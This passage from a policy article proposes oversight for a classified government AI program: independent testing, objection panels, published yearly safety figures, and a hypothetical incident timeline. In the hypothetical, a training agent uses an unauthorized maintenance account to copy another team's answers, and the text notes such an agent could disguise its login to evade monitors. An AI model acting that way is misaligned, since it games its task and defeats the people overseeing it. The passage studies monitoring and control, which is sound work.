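The fellow would assign the testing to federally funded research centers such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which already have cleared staff and secure computers. The centers would report whether a model exceeds the threshold, falls below it or can't be placed with confidence, and the NSA's director would still decide. The proposal estimates the cost at $30 million to $75 million in the first year and $20 million to $50 million a year after that.

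These centers depend on the agencies that sponsor them for money, not on AI companies, so they are reasonably independent judges of a company's model. The proposal would have the Pentagon pay, however, and if the Pentagon were also developing the model, its own contractors would be judging its work. The same centers could still do the testing for a classified program, but Congress or the second department should pay for it.

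A researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy sees more value in the current order and considers classified benchmarks and closer work with industry important steps toward managing the risks more systematically. There is a good case for keeping tests secret, since publishing them could show an adversary what to look for and let developers train a model to pass. A cleared reviewer can check a test without making it public.

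Reviewers also need to hear from people inside the program. Hastings-Woodhouse would copy a Nuclear Regulatory Commission process in which an employee's technical objection goes to a panel of three, ideally from outside that employee's chain of command. An employee of the AI project could stay anonymous by having someone else present the case, and the panel would have to try to resolve the objection. Current law protects federal contractors who report a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, but early evidence about an AI model is rarely that definite. She suggests protecting anyone who reasonably believes that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely.

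### Yearly results

A classified program could publish figures on its safety record without describing how a model works. It could report how many events it had in each reporting category, how many runs it halted, how often its staff answered serious alarms in time, and how many outside recommendations it had rejected.

The strongest objection is that the numbers can still reveal something. A rival might infer from a sudden jump in reports that a new model had started training. The program could delay the totals by a year, or give the detailed figures to Congress and publish only annual ones. The Pentagon's inspector general already reports in roughly this way. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the defense secretary must send the inspector general's findings to Congress twice a year, and a public version, without material that would harm national security, is due within 60 days.

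The law should require publication. The voluntary framework was still unpublished in August even though it wasn't classified, and a program that had a bad year would have much more reason to delay.

### A hypothetical case

Suppose a contractor is training a secret model at an isolated government site. In one exercise, agents have to repair a piece of software. At 2 a.m. on a Saturday, one agent uses a maintenance account to open another team's files and copy the answer. The model has never accessed a computer outside the site, and nobody has been hurt. The times below are assumptions, based loosely on the proposals above and on the Navy's rules for its shipyards.

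| Time after the alarm | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 minutes | A monitoring system flags the login. The operator on watch checks the run's written limits and sees that they don't include the account. |
| 10 minutes | She can't explain the login, so she tells the duty officer to halt the run. He does so without calling a manager. |
| 20 minutes | The government's representative checks his own copy of the records and calls headquarters. |
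| 1 hour | The operator's written report reaches the director and the safety staff of both departments. |
| 4 hours | The representative finds that agents first used the account nine days earlier. Someone had dismissed two alarms. The director informs the board. |
| 24 hours | Headquarters warns the program's other training sites, and one of them finds the same behavior. |
| 10 days | Investigators report that the exercise had been rewarding agents for stealing answers. Cleared outsiders test the proposed fix. |
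| 5 weeks | The director signs a new safety case, and the board allows training to resume from a copy saved before the first theft. |

If the program had no definition of a reportable event, the operator would see a completed task, a high score and no damage. She might mention the theft to a colleague, but no rule would require her to report it, and training would continue to reward it.

An unqualified operator would probably dismiss the alarm, making it the third dismissed. She may not know which accounts the agents should be using, and most alarms that week were false.

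If the person monitoring a training run understands the alarm but can't stop the run, she has to wake a manager. He wants the results by Monday and asks her to keep watching. By 9 a.m. on Monday, the model has trained for another 55 hours, and investigators have much more to work through.

Without the representative, headquarters relies on what the contractor says. The contractor truthfully describes one odd login and a closed account, but nobody at headquarters learns about the previous nine days. The program may therefore restart from a copy that has already learned to steal.

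The director's protection matters later, when the defense secretary wants the model for an operation in three weeks. If the secretary can fire the director without anyone else's approval, the director may agree to restart the model after ten days with the account closed. Requiring a second department's signature for the firing won't help much if both departments badly want the model.

Without the board and the outside reviewers, the decision is left to the people who designed the exercise, and they would like their fix to work. They close the account, rerun the exercise and see no theft. An outsider might ask whether the agents would use a different account, and test that before anyone restarts the run. The outsider might also miss this, but someone other than the designers would have had a chance to notice it.

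If headquarters doesn't warn the other sites about an incident, the same thing can happen there, as when workers at Chazhma Bay repeated the accident at Severodvinsk. Without yearly totals, Congress can't see a rise from four such incidents one year to 30 the next.

All of these rules depend on an alarm going off first. If the agent had disguised its login well enough to avoid one, the operator would have had nothing to judge and the representative's records would have looked normal.

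The office could test for this by having its staff secretly stage violations. If the monitors caught all 20 staged logins, their true miss rate for logins like those could still be as high as 14 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Catching 300 out of 300 would lower that limit to about 1 percent. But the staff can only stage violations they have thought of, and the model may find others.
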